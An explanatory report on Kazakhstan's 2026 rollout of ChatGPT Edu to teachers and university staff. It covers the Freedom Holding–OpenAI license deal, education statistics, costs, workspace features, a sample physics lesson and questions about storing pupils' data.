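# Kazakhstan's national rollout of ChatGPT Edu: licenses, teacher training and the new school curriculum

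## What Kazakhstan announced and the school system it applies to

In 2026 Kazakhstan, a Central Asian country of about 20 million people, began giving its teachers and university staff free access to ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that the American company OpenAI sells to educational institutions. Each license lets one named person use the service for a set period, though the holder may never log in. The country's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI provides for at least 165,000 licenses a year over three years, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*. The Times of Central Asia reports that private money covers the whole cost. The ministry in charge of schools planned to connect more people, 200,000 educators during 2026, according to El.kz's March news report *ChatGPT Edu in Kazakhstan*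 (2026).

Alongside the licenses, the state is training teachers to use AI and teaching pupils about it. By September 2025, more than 200,000 teachers had completed a free course on AI in education, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Free AI Training for Teachers Nationwide*. The deputy education minister, Asylbek Akhmetzhanov, has since promised that more than 200,000 will gain practical AI skills during 2026, according to *Implementation of the President's Instructions* (2026); the two groups probably overlap. Pupils study AI topics within the computing subjects that schools already teach, according to *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan’s School AI Rollout* (Pokidaev, August 2026). They do not get licenses under the memorandum. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set the rules for AI in schools by decree in May, and three months later he publicly complained that his government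 had not carried it out properly.

### What ChatGPT is, and why a teacher might want it

ChatGPT runs on large language models, which are programs that predict text. Given the words so far, a model calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of writing, then on sample answers and ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions. The user types a request in ordinary language and receives a summary, a quiz, a letter or computer code. This process does not guarantee that the text is true. Today's models make fewer factual mistakes than those of a few years ago, and they can search the web or read files that the user uploads, but a fluent answer may still contain an error such as an invented date, so someone has to check it.

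ChatGPT Edu appeals to teachers mostly because it could save them time. El.kz lists its uses as drafting lesson plans, writing assignments and tests, adapting materials for particular pupils, proposing assessment criteria and making a first pass over pupils' work, in Kazakh, Russian or English. The teacher still gives the final grade. The list dates from before the official launch of the school pilot, so it describes intentions, and its promise of a lesson plan "in seconds" doesn't include the time needed to check the plan. There is also some work that no chatbot can take off teachers' hands. At the annual August conference of teachers, Tokayev objected to excessive paperwork, which a language model can plausibly help with, but also to schools pulling teachers into repair work and public events, according to TPS-IL's *Kazakhstan President Calls for Education Reforms to Prepare Youth for Digital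 Economy* (2026).

Many people in Kazakhstan knew ChatGPT before the state began distributing it. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries with a high level of AI* gives the main results from data on consumer accounts that OpenAI showed officials. Kazakhstan ranks among the top 30 countries, while Kyrgyzstan comes 52nd and Uzbekistan 58th in consumer use per head. People aged 18 to 34 send 72% of the messages, and about 23% of messages in March 2026 were about work. These figures cover everyone with a consumer account, including students, and don't separate out teachers, so they are weak evidence of how a village school will take to ChatGPT Edu.

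### The education system in figures

Kazakhstan had 8,048 general schools and 3,964,169 pupils in 2025, according to the Bureau of National Statistics' *General Education School by Area*. Officials tend to say 4.1 million pupils, as they did in two publications from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *President's Instructions*, before the 2025 school year, and *Educational programmes and standards in Kazakhstan have been revised*, in August 2026. The Ministry of Education counted fewer at the end of the 2025–26 year, a little over 3.9 million. Tengrinews' *Record number of schoolchildren recorded in Kazakhstan* breaks that count down by grade. About 1.58 million of those pupils, or 40%, were in the first four grades, so a good part of the new AI content has to suit children who are still learning to read and write.

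School runs to grade 11, but many pupils leave after grade 9. In 2025–26 there were about 364,000 ninth-graders and 232,000 tenth-graders. A large share of those who leave go to vocational colleges, where 73.4% of students entered with nine years of schooling, according to the Bureau of National Statistics. This is one reason the licenses cover colleges as well as schools.

About 65% of schools are rural, and they teach 39% of the pupils. The average rural school has 293 pupils and the average urban one 863. The gap has been widening for years. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of urban schools rose from 1,843 to 2,814 and urban enrollment nearly doubled, while the number of rural schools fell from 5,996 to 5,234. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, 2,600 schools, close to a third of the total, are "small schools", which have so few pupils that one teacher often takes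 several grades in the same room. The government has chosen ten small schools, in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions, for its first classroom pilot with AI.

Most children now start school in Kazakh. Of the first-graders whose papers schools had accepted by August 18, 2026, 71.1% chose Kazakh as the language of instruction, 26.6% Russian and 2.3% another language, according to *Биыл 1-сыныпқа қабылданған балалардың 71 пайызы қазақ тілінде білім алмақ* (2026) from Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The shares may be different in older grades. Of the 6,950 schools counted by the Eurasian Research Institute, 3,606, or roughly half, teach in both Kazakh and Russian, and 1,121 teach only in Russian. Those data are from about 2023 and probably leave out private schools, since the total is close to the official number of state schools at the time. ChatGPT Edu therefore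 has to work well in Kazakh to be of much use to the majority, and in both languages to be useful to many schools.

The number of teachers is the most important figure for judging claims about training and licenses, but also the least reliable. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Reforms in Education* gives 406,000 school teachers for 2024–25, 8,000 more than the year before. This is consistent with the 399,474 for 2023–24 in the Bureau of National Statistics' *Education in the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2024). But the same compilation lists only 344,965 for the previous year, and for three years in a row it shows more teachers in daytime schools than in all schools, which is impossible. Two series seem to be swapped in the last column. About 406,000 is still the best available total. There may be a few thousand more posts to fill, since Tokayev said in August 2026 that the country needed more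 than 5,000 additional teachers (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026).

The school ministry plans to connect kindergarten staff and college teachers as well as school teachers. There were 99,330 kindergarten staff in 2023, and the latest count by the Bureau of National Statistics found 38,684 college teachers. Adding these to the 406,000 school teachers gives a workforce of about 544,000, although the three numbers come from different years. 200,000 licenses would reach 37% of this workforce. Dividing the licenses by school teachers alone gives 49%, which overstates the coverage.

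Universities are a much smaller and more stable group of employers. The Bureau of National Statistics recorded 678,100 students and 38,014 university teachers at the start of 2025–26. Student numbers had risen by 14% in two years, from 592,694 in 2023–24, while the number of teachers had grown by less than 2%.

| Level | Institutions | Pupils or students | Teaching staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
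| Preschools | over 12,000 (2026) | over 1 million (2026) | 99,330 (2023) | Prime Minister of Kazakhstan; Bureau of National Statistics |
| Schools | 8,048 (2025) | 3,964,169 (2025) | about 406,000 (2024–25) | Bureau of National Statistics; Prime Minister of Kazakhstan |
| Colleges | 706, plus 35 branches (2025–26) | 562,000 (2025–26) | 38,684, plus 5,170 industrial trainers (2025–26) | Bureau of National Statistics; Bureau of National Statistics |
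| Universities | 112 (2023–24) | 678,100 (2025–26) | 38,014 (2025–26) | Bureau of National Statistics; Bureau of National Statistics; Bureau of National Statistics |

### Two education ministries

The Ministry of Education, under Zhuldyz Suleimenova, is responsible for the first three rows of that table. English-language reports sometimes translate its name as the Ministry of Enlightenment. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education is responsible for universities and research. Its minister, Sayasat Nurbek, announced 89,457 state scholarships for 2026–27, according to Kabar's *Kazakhstan to provide 90,000 scholarship grants* (2026). A single ministry did both jobs until 2022, and the Ministry of Education's website still lists science among its responsibilities.

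The split affects the rollout because universities and schools have moved at different speeds. Universities already share a standard on the ethical, legal and organizational side of AI use, while in August 2026 Tokayev was still telling the government to introduce a similar one for schools and colleges. Universities are also far easier to gather. Representatives of 98 of them attended a seminar on ChatGPT Edu on June 3, 2026, according to its host, the International Educational Corporation, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming Part of Kazakhstan’s Higher Education System* (2026). The country's 8,000 schools are too many to gather this way, so the Ministry of Education has to work through regional authorities.

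### The national policy behind it

Kazakhstan has declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. In a speech on November 19, Tokayev recalled this and listed the measures that had come with it: an AI law, a Digital Code and a dedicated ministry, according to *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI* (Гринько, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev heads that ministry, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which signed the memorandum with OpenAI. The lower house of parliament approved the AI law in September 2025. That version bans emotion analysis, requires labels on deepfakes and limits the sharing of confidential data with neural networks, according to Kupbayeva's *Tokayev announces pilot project with ChatGPT for education in Kazakhstan*. The Digital Code is the broader statute, covering digital services and data in general.

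President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has tied himself closely to the program. He reached the agreements with OpenAI during a visit to the United States in September 2025. In October he chaired the first meeting of a council on AI and told it that the country could not withstand global competition without the technology, according to the presidential website (Akorda, *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council*, 2025). In January 2026 Kazakhstan joined the first group of OpenAI's Education for Countries, a program for deployments with national governments. The other members are Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors, according to Bernama's *Kazakhstan to Introduce ChatGPT Edu into National Education System* (2026). The decree on schools followed in May, and Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Adopts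 Decree to Introduce AI into Secondary Education System* (2026) reported it on the 12th. Tokayev's stated aim is economic. He told the teachers in August that AI tools are "not amusing toys, but a means of earning a living".

Large round numbers are common in this setting and should be checked against the size of the system. In autumn 2025 Tokayev said that more than 540,000 students had completed AI-Sana, a national AI skills program. If all of them were at university, they would make up about 80% of the country's university students, within a year of the program's start. That is possible only if most of them completed just a short course.

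The government is also restricting children's screen use. Radio Azattyq reported that from the 2026–27 school year pupils may not use smartphones in lessons unless the curriculum specifically provides for it, and Tokayev wants a law to keep under-16s off social media. For the same school year, the Ministry of Education has made several subjects compulsory, including the constitution, law and personal safety, and has replaced formal end-of-unit and end-of-term tests in primary school with day-to-day assessment. Tokayev told the August conference that reforms should not exhaust teachers and that officials should verify that each one works before introducing it.

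### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | School year begins with the first AI content in the subjects "Digital Literacy" and "Informatics" | Prime Minister of Kazakhstan |
| September 11, 2025 | Ministry of Education reports over 200,000 completions of the free AI course for teachers | The Astana Times |
| October 1, 2025 | First meeting of the president's AI council | Akorda |
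| November 6, 2025 | Signing of the memorandum with OpenAI in Washington | Government of Kazakhstan |
| January 21, 2026 | AI ministry announces that Kazakhstan has joined Education for Countries | Bernama |
| March 11, 2026 | Report of the plan to connect 200,000 educators | El.kz |
| May 2026 | Presidential decree on AI in secondary education | Kemelova |
| June 3, 2026 | ChatGPT Edu seminar for 98 universities | International Educational Corporation |
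| August 18, 2026 | Suleimenova reports to the government on a plan for AI in schools for 2026–2029 | Prime Minister of Kazakhstan |
| August 26, 2026 | Tokayev criticizes the delays at the teachers' conference | Pokidaev |
| September 1, 2026 | Scheduled start of the pilot in ten small schools | Pokidaev |
| November 19, 2026 | Tokayev says that university teachers have received access to ChatGPT Edu | Гринько |

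## Who signed, who pays and how many licenses there are

Two agreements provide for the licenses. Five parties signed the first, the memorandum, in Washington on November 6, 2025: the AI ministry, the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, the national telecommunications operator Kazakhtelecom, Freedom Holding Corp. and OpenAI. The Ministry of Education did not sign, although its kindergartens, schools and colleges were to get most of the licenses. The Government of Kazakhstan announced a minimum of 165,000 licenses a year for three years. That comes to 495,000 annual licenses, but they would serve about 165,000 people at a time.

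A memorandum of understanding usually sets out what the parties intend and leaves payment terms to a contract. The contract followed by January 2026. Astana Hub, a technology park that shares in the licenses, calls it the "main agreement" and lists the signatories as OpenAI, Freedom Holding Corp. and Bilim Group, a Kazakh education technology company. Unless there are further documents, the ministries have a statement of intent, and the obligations to deliver and pay are between the three companies.

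It is also unclear whether the three years carried over into the contract. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools* reports that Freedom has secured "165,000 annual ChatGPT Edu licenses", which could mean licenses every year or licenses that last one year. Freedom's own announcements do little to clarify this. The day after the ceremony, Freedom Holding Corp. (2025) described a "strategic agreement" (almost certainly the memorandum) between the government, OpenAI and itself, under which 165,000 educators would gain access.

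### What each party supplies and gains

According to the Cyprus Mail, Freedom pays, OpenAI provides the platform with support in Kazakh and Russian, and the government coordinates the ministries and institutions. Teachers get access through BilimClass, a school platform run by Bilim Group, which DKNews.kz describes as the technology integration partner. Kazakhtelecom's role is unclear, since none of these accounts mentions a task for it and an August 2026 press release from Freedom omits it from the list of signatories.

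The government gets a national program without spending budget money on licenses. Kazakhstan is also among the first countries in OpenAI's education program, which Freedom's chief executive, Timur Turlov, credits to the agreement (*Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan*, 2026).

Freedom's reasons have to do with its business, which Turlov founded as a brokerage in Kazakhstan in 2011. The group now also owns a bank, insurers and ticketing and grocery services, and lists its shares on Nasdaq in New York. Much of this is available through one phone app, the SuperApp, which had 5.2 million registered users in March 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. According to Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the group adds services to the app by building them itself or by buying companies that already have them and moving those purchases onto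 its common system.

Bilim Group fits that pattern. Rauan Kenzhekhanuly founded it in 2011, and its products include digital lessons, school administration, accounting, tutoring and libraries. They have about 1 million users a day. On August 6, 2026, Freedom Holding Corp. (2026) announced, in *Freedom Holding Corp. acquires a stake in Bilim Group*, that it had become a "principal participant" in the company. The competition agency had approved the deal. Freedom did not disclose the stake's size or price. Turlov said he planned to bring education services into the SuperApp and further develop the cooperation with OpenAI. Freedom and Bilim already had a scheme under which Freedom's bank can reward pupils with excellent results.

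So the sponsor now owns part of the company that connects teachers to the product it sponsors. When the parties signed the memorandum, Freedom could look like a donor from outside the school system. Since August it has had a commercial interest in how many teachers and families use BilimClass, and the licenses give teachers a good reason to use it. The published facts show nothing improper in this, and Freedom may simply want a say in a project it is paying for.

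The deal also gives Freedom a credential with the state. When Freedom joined a state plan for an AI cluster, Turlov cited its experience with NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster*. The NVIDIA agreement is for an AI computing center in Kazakhstan that could cost more than $2 billion. Turlov presents it alongside the OpenAI deal as a separate project, but bne IntelliNews' *Net income at Freedom Holding Corp more than doubles in fiscal 2026* describes the licenses as part of the computing center initiative, which Freedom is pursuing with the AI ministry. Turlov's account is probably more reliable, since he signed for both.

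### What the licenses cost

The parties' announcements don't include a price. The official statement that private money covers the whole project, without external grants, applies to the licenses. Public money presumably pays for most of the other costs, which include teachers' time and the schools' computers and internet connections.

As a rough estimate, 165,000 licenses would cost $29.7 million a year, or about $89 million over three years. This assumes the $15 a month that Stanford University's *OpenAI ChatGPT Edu Rates* lists for a standard license for university affiliates. The true figure is probably lower, because a buyer of that many licenses in a middle-income country can expect a discount, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want the deal.

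Freedom could afford even the higher figure, but it would be a noticeable expense. The group reported revenue of about $2.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, and Freedom Holding Corp. says that it gave $61.1 million through its charitable foundation that year. At Stanford's rate, the licenses would cost the equivalent of 1.4% of the revenue but nearly half of the giving. They would also take most of a quarter's profit. *Financial results for Q1 FY2027* shows net profit of just over $31.7 million for April to June (Freedom Holding Corp., 2026). Freedom does not say whether the foundation pays for the licenses or the group treats them as a business expense, which could help show whether it sees the program as charity or as marketing.

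### 165,000, 200,000 or 265,000

In January 2026, Astana Hub published the split of the original 165,000 licenses. The table compares it with the number of staff in each part of the system.

| Recipients | Licenses | Staff | Licenses per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergartens, schools and colleges | 100,000 | about 544,000 | 18 |
| Universities | 62,800 | 38,014 teachers, plus administrators | 165 per 100 teachers |
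| Astana Hub | 2,200 | not applicable | not applicable |

The universities' share of the licenses is enough for every university teacher in the country, with almost 25,000 left for administrators, while fewer than one in five people who work in kindergartens, schools and colleges could get one. One reason may be that the ministry for universities signed the memorandum and the ministry for schools did not, although Turlov says all three ministries agreed to the split. Universities may also have been easier to start with.

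The 200,000 figure comes from the Ministry of Education's March 2026 plan. El.kz reported that the ministry had distributed its 100,000 licenses among preschools, schools and colleges, and planned another 100,000 for the second half of the year. All 200,000 were for the staff of those institutions, so the figure is not an update of the national 165,000.

Later announcements don't mention the second batch arriving. In June 2026 the Ministry of Science and Higher Education was still giving the national number as 165,000, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). In August, with the second half of the year under way, Freedom wrote that more than 160,000 teachers had gained access. In his November 19 speech, as Гринько reports it, Tokayev mentioned access only for university teachers, but he was speaking at a forum on higher education and had no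 particular reason to bring up schools. These reports are weak evidence that the second batch had not gone out by August, and they give no indication of whether it has gone out since.

It is also unclear who would pay for more licenses. Turlov said in February that Freedom had financed 165,000. The words "at least" in the memorandum allow for more but don't oblige anyone to buy them. At Stanford's rate, another 100,000 would cost $18 million a year, so someone would have to deliberately decide to fund them.

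If the second batch was issued on top of the first, the national total is 265,000: 200,000 for the school ministry's institutions, 62,800 for universities and 2,200 for Astana Hub. If it was not, the total is still 165,000. The ministry might also reach 200,000 people without new licenses by reassigning those of staff who never log in, though no official has described such a plan. A national total of 200,000 is the least likely, because it would have to include the universities' licenses, and El.kz gives that figure only for schools, colleges and kindergartens. The 165,000 total is the only one with more than one source, and neither the ministry nor Freedom has published a count.

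Far fewer people were using the service at first: OpenAI counted 44,000 active educators in the first month.

### Pilot or national rollout

Sources disagree on whether the program is a pilot. El.kz calls it a pilot project of the Ministry of Education. DKNews.kz states, "This is not a pilot project", in an article that reads much like a press release and carries a photograph from Bilim Group. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Joins OpenAI’s Education for Countries Initiative* (2026) also rejects the word "pilot" and describes the program as "core infrastructure".

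Each side has a point. The program is national in its geography, since OpenAI reports that it reaches all 20 regions, a count that includes the three largest cities. In the schools it is also partial, with 18 licenses for every 100 staff. The choice of word would matter more if it settled what happens next. A pilot normally ends with a decision to extend, change or stop the project, on the basis of results that someone agreed to measure beforehand. The announcements contain no such test, so even the school ministry's "pilot" looks more like the first stage of a rollout. (The pilot in ten small schools is a different project, which comes under the May decree.)

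### Whether students hold licenses

Forbes Kazakhstan reports that the 165,000 licenses have gone to educational institutions, teachers, students and researchers. This conflicts with the memorandum, which provides them for "educators and staff", and with Astana Hub, which says the university share is for faculty and administrators.

Some students do have access, though. Astana Hub says its licenses will help learners at Tomorrow School, where students teach each other programming without conventional lectures, and in Tech Orda, a technology training program. That could make the statement literally true for up to 2,200 people. Universities might also be passing spare licenses to students, but even if every license not needed for a university teacher went to a student, fewer than 4% of the country's 678,100 university students would have one. It is safest to treat the program as one for staff,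 with a small exception at Astana Hub.

### OpenAI's Education for Countries

Kazakhstan's deal is one of several under Education for Countries, which OpenAI launched on January 21, 2026, as part of a broader effort called OpenAI for Countries. Kazakh officials gave a different list of founding members from OpenAI's at the time. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* (2026) includes Singapore and omits Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy. Turlov also named Singapore in February. OpenAI's list is more reliable, and it did not include Singapore until May 20, when the company announced at a conference in London that the country was joining.

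In the May announcement, *The next phase of OpenAI’s Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) describes three pillars:

- **Research.** Each deployment is supposed to begin as a research partnership, using a set of OpenAI tools for measuring what students learn.
- **Tools.** Education systems get ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and access for their own software developers, adapted to local teaching.
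- **Training.** Teachers get courses and certificates in using AI.

The members have done very different things under these headings. Estonia gives ChatGPT Edu to more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, and the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to study the effects on learning. Jordan reports that over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj. The Greek entry in OpenAI's list of results is about a startup accelerator. Kazakhstan stands out for the number of educators in its ChatGPT Edu deployment, but the results OpenAI gives for it concern training and use, and the company names no study of learning there comparable to Estonia's. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, Valerie Focke, who leads OpenAI's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that "ongoing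 research" supports the rollout, but she did not name a project. Kazakhstan therefore has the second and third pillars in place, but there is little public information about the first.

In *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) says that rollouts typically start with educators, and that high school students then get access through small pilots. Kazakhstan has taken the first step. The government decides whether pupils get access next, and its new limits on phones and social media suggest that it would be cautious.

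OpenAI's stated reason for taking part is to narrow what it calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them. Schools and universities can help because nearly everyone passes through them. A commercial interest is also easy to infer, since people who learn to work with ChatGPT are more likely to want it and pay for it later. Kevin Mills, who speaks for OpenAI in the government's announcement of the memorandum, heads "GTM" ("go-to-market", or bringing a product to customers) for education and government programs.

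OpenAI also hopes for more business in Kazakhstan. Focke told The Astana Times that the potential for wider collaboration was "enormous" and mentioned public services. An OpenAI delegation that visited in June 2026 met universities but also spoke to officials and businesses about introducing AI into organizations, according to Forbes Kazakhstan. The Government of Kazakhstan reports that the delegation discussed future areas of partnership with Madiyev, the AI minister, on the same trip. These wider interests mean that a low price or generous support may be worth it to OpenAI for reasons that have little to do with schools, even if the education program is sincere.

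### After the three years

If the memorandum's three years run from its signing, they end in November 2028. If Freedom stopped paying then, the state would have to pay up to about $30 million a year at Stanford's rate, or $48 million if 265,000 people hold licenses by that time. Otherwise it would have to withdraw a tool that many teachers had rearranged their work around. OpenAI would know this when setting its price, so the state would risk negotiating from a weaker position once teachers relied on the tool.

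The terms can also change in the meantime. UMKC's *OpenAI ChatGPT*, a notice to users at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, warns that OpenAI "is restructuring offerings and price structure for all global customers". A contract may protect Kazakhstan from such changes until it expires, but probably not afterward.

Leaving ChatGPT Edu would probably be easier than leaving many kinds of school software. The lesson plans, tests and letters that teachers make with ChatGPT are ordinary documents that they can keep, and knowing how to write a clear request and check the answer is useful with any chatbot. Custom GPTs (assistants that users set up inside ChatGPT with their own instructions and files), shared workspaces and the connection to BilimClass would need rebuilding elsewhere, which would be a large inconvenience if tens of thousands of people faced it in the same month. Other companies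 sell similar products, and Kazakh researchers have helped to build two national language models, KazLLM and AlemLLM. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing behind any of these tools.

Officials have mostly responded to a different worry, that AI will replace teachers. When they come close to the question of dependence, they talk about skills. In January the higher education minister, Nurbek, said, "We are not training users of artificial intelligence, we are training its creators." Suleimenova, the education minister, said that the country needed a generation able to use AI critically instead of consuming it passively. Tokayev argued in November that technological self-reliance depends above all on education and science. This argument has some merit, because a country with its own AI specialists can judge what it is buying and has more choice of suppliers. But training those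 specialists takes many years, and the sponsorship may last only two more years.

OpenAI's answer, as Focke gave it, is that success depends less on the tool than on steady teacher training, a curriculum that makes real use of AI and measurement of the outcomes. This is good advice, and most of it would still be useful with another supplier. In the published interview, she did not say what schools would pay later. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* says that governments increasingly treat AI as "essential education infrastructure", which strengthens the objection because a school system can't easily give up something essential.

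The best reason to expect the licenses to continue is Freedom's self-interest. It has bought into Bilim Group, wants education services in its SuperApp and hopes to build a computing center with the AI ministry, so it would have much to lose by cutting off the country's teachers. It may well renew, but the schools would then depend on the plans and finances of a brokerage and banking group as well as on OpenAI. S&P, the credit rating agency, rates the parent company B-, well below investment grade, with a stable outlook. Neither the ministries nor Freedom has announced who would take over the payments if Freedom's plans changed.

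## What teachers get and where their data goes

ChatGPT Edu works much like ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies. Teachers use it inside a workspace, a closed area of ChatGPT where members of an institution can share material and an administrator decides which features they see. OpenAI lists the main tools as web browsing, file uploads and data analysis. For data analysis, ChatGPT writes and runs small programs to work on a file, such as a spreadsheet of test results.

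### Features in late 2026

The memorandum promises teachers OpenAI's latest models, but administrators control which ones they can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, users choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, from "Instant" to "Extra High", with a "Pro" setting above that. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind "Pro", is off by default in Edu workspaces, as is the newer GPT-6.2, which OpenAI offers as a preview outside the ordinary chat window. The workspace owner has to switch them on, for everyone or for particular roles. Two Kazakh teachers with the same license could therefore be using different models if different people run their workspaces.

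The limits on use are less clear. OpenAI promises Edu users "substantially higher message limits than ChatGPT Free", but it uses the phrase "virtually unlimited messages" for the Enterprise plan. At some institutions, users also share a pool of credits for the more demanding features. Taylor (2026) explains on the University of Colorado Colorado Springs help site that users there may get a limit message because the pool has run out. In workspaces with credits, a minute of voice conversation uses 1.25 credits, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

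Administrators can set a monthly limit for each person, but the "No limit" setting is easy to misread. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that for a group, it means the workspace's default limit still applies. For overages, it removes the cap on extra use, which OpenAI may then bill. The Kazakh parties have not announced whether their licenses come with credits or who would pay for any extra use.

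The memorandum promised custom GPTs, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI and Freedom Holding back digital education in Kazakhstan* (2025) described how teachers would tailor them to subjects, lesson planning and assessment criteria. OpenAI is now replacing them with plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create custom GPTs on October 26, 2026, and their existing ones retire on December 11. Edu customers have to follow the notices in their own workspaces for their dates, so Kazakh teachers may have longer. But a teacher who has built a custom GPT for lesson plans will have to move it to a plugin or have an administrator do so.

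OpenAI has also added features that may matter more to school staff. Since September 2026, members can share folders with named colleagues or the whole workspace and use ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word to draft or shorten documents. Administrators can turn off both features.

The table compares ChatGPT Edu with a free account. It draws on OpenAI's pages, Taylor and the University of Georgia's *ChatGPT Edu Plans and Features Comparison*.

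| | ChatGPT Edu | Free ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Current models that the workspace allows | Limited access to the default model and selected tools | University of Georgia |
| Speed | High priority | Slower when demand is high | University of Georgia |
| Training on conversations | No | Yes, unless the user opts out | Taylor |
| New custom GPTs | Yes, where the workspace still allows them | No | OpenAI |
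| Central administration | Yes | No | Taylor |

These differences are modest for a teacher who occasionally wants a lesson plan, which a free account can also write. They matter more to someone who uses the service all day or uploads pupils' work.

### From the ministry to a working account

Schools got the largest share of the Ministry of Education's 100,000 licenses, according to El.kz, but the ministry has not published a formula for dividing them. At the average of 18 licenses per 100 staff, a school with 50 teachers would get nine, and someone, perhaps the head or the regional authority, would have to choose who gets them.

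A chosen teacher then activates the license through BilimClass, according to DKNews.kz. BilimClass would be a natural place to check that the person teaches at the school, but neither Bilim Group nor the ministries have explained how the check works. OpenAI offers two tools that could help. Single sign-on lets teachers log in to ChatGPT with a login the institution has already verified, and SCIM creates and removes accounts automatically when a staff list changes. Removal is as important as the first check, because a teacher who changes jobs should lose access to the old school's shared files.

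Someone who already has a personal account may have an extra step. The University of Tartu in Estonia tells its staff in *ChatGPT Education* that if they once registered with their university address, ChatGPT will offer to transfer their data and delete the old account. Since October 2026, people in this position have had seven days to save a copy of their conversations, and they cannot enter the new workspace until they have moved or closed the old account. The rule applies only where the institution has proved to OpenAI that it controls the email domain, so Kazakh teachers who sign up with private addresses may never encounter it.

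It is also unclear who runs the workspace. OpenAI defines three basic roles: owner, administrator and member. Owners decide on models, sharing and how long conversations are kept. The official statement that Astana Hub published in January 2026 promises educational institutions "a dedicated secure workspace", which could mean one for each institution or one for many of them. The owner might be a university, the ministry or Bilim Group. *K-12 Workspace Settings* (2026), OpenAI's advice for those who run school workspaces, recommends turning off all early-access features, among other things.

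For help, teachers can presumably turn first to Bilim Group and then to OpenAI's own support in Kazakh and Russian.

### A grade 7 lesson, as an illustration

Suppose a physics teacher is planning a 40-minute lesson on density for grade 7. Some of her pupils still find division hard, and others finish everything early. She asks ChatGPT for a lesson at two levels of difficulty, with a ten-point test and marking criteria. She also gives it the language of instruction, the relevant page of the national program and a list of her equipment: kitchen scales, measuring cylinders and a box of stones. Without these details, she would probably get a generic plan. She doesn't need to enter anything about individual pupils.

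ChatGPT returns a plan with a short demonstration, an experiment, two worksheets, the test and an answer key. Both worksheets use the rule that density is mass divided by volume. On the easier one, a metal block has a mass of 54 g and a volume of 20 cm³. Pupils calculate a density of 2.7 g/cm³ and use a table to identify the metal as aluminum.

On the harder worksheet, a 270 g aluminum ball displaces 150 cm³ of water, and pupils have to say whether it is solid. Solid aluminum of that mass would take up only 100 cm³, so the ball must contain 50 cm³ of empty space. A similar question in the test is worth three points, one each for the volume of the metal, the size of the hollow and the units.

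Today's models rarely get arithmetic like this wrong. They are more likely to make errors because they lack information about the class or have missed something in the program. The plan might include buoyancy, which these pupils have not studied yet, or cite a learning objective that isn't in the program. The experiment might need a stone that is too big for the cylinder. The easier worksheet might have simpler sums but longer sentences, which would make it harder for a child who reads slowly.

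Marking criteria need the most careful checking, because a mistake there affects every pupil. The key might accept 2.7 g/cm³ and reject 2,700 kg/m³, which is the same density in other units, or the points might not add up to the intended total. The teacher has to work through the test herself, add up the points, try the experiment and compare the objectives with the official program. If she teaches in Kazakh, she also has to check the scientific terms.

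After a test, a teacher could photograph the answers and ask ChatGPT to suggest grades. The ministry allows this but requires the teacher to give the final grade. If a pupil writes "50" without units, ChatGPT may suggest two points out of three, and the teacher decides whether that is fair.

The rule makes clear who is responsible for the grades, but not how carefully that person must check the suggested marks. A teacher who accepts thirty of them without reading the answers has still issued the grades herself. Reading each answer before looking at the suggested mark would be safer, but would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

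### What happens to information about pupils

The photographs of the test probably show pupils' names. A teacher might also upload a table of grades, ask for advice about a child's behavior or draft a letter that mentions a family's circumstances. Kazakhstan's personal data law covers names, year and place of birth, addresses and individual identification numbers, among other things, according to Morgan Lewis' *Data protection in Kazakhstan*. The law firm REVERA points out in *AI Use in Kazakhstan* that the law applies whenever an AI system receives, analyzes or uses information about an individual.

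Replacing names with "Pupil A" and "Pupil B" helps, but less so in small schools. In a class of four, anyone who knows the village can identify the girl who moved there in March. Data might also reach ChatGPT without anyone typing it. The Cyprus Mail says ChatGPT Edu can connect to learning management systems and institutional databases, and Bilim Group's products include school administration tools. Bilim Group has not described what information, if any, passes between BilimClass and ChatGPT beyond the login.

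OpenAI lets new Edu customers choose where to store their conversations and files, at no extra cost. Its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kazakhstan is not one of them. Even when a customer has chosen a region, user logins, billing details, workspace settings and anything ChatGPT sends to an outside app or a web search may be elsewhere.

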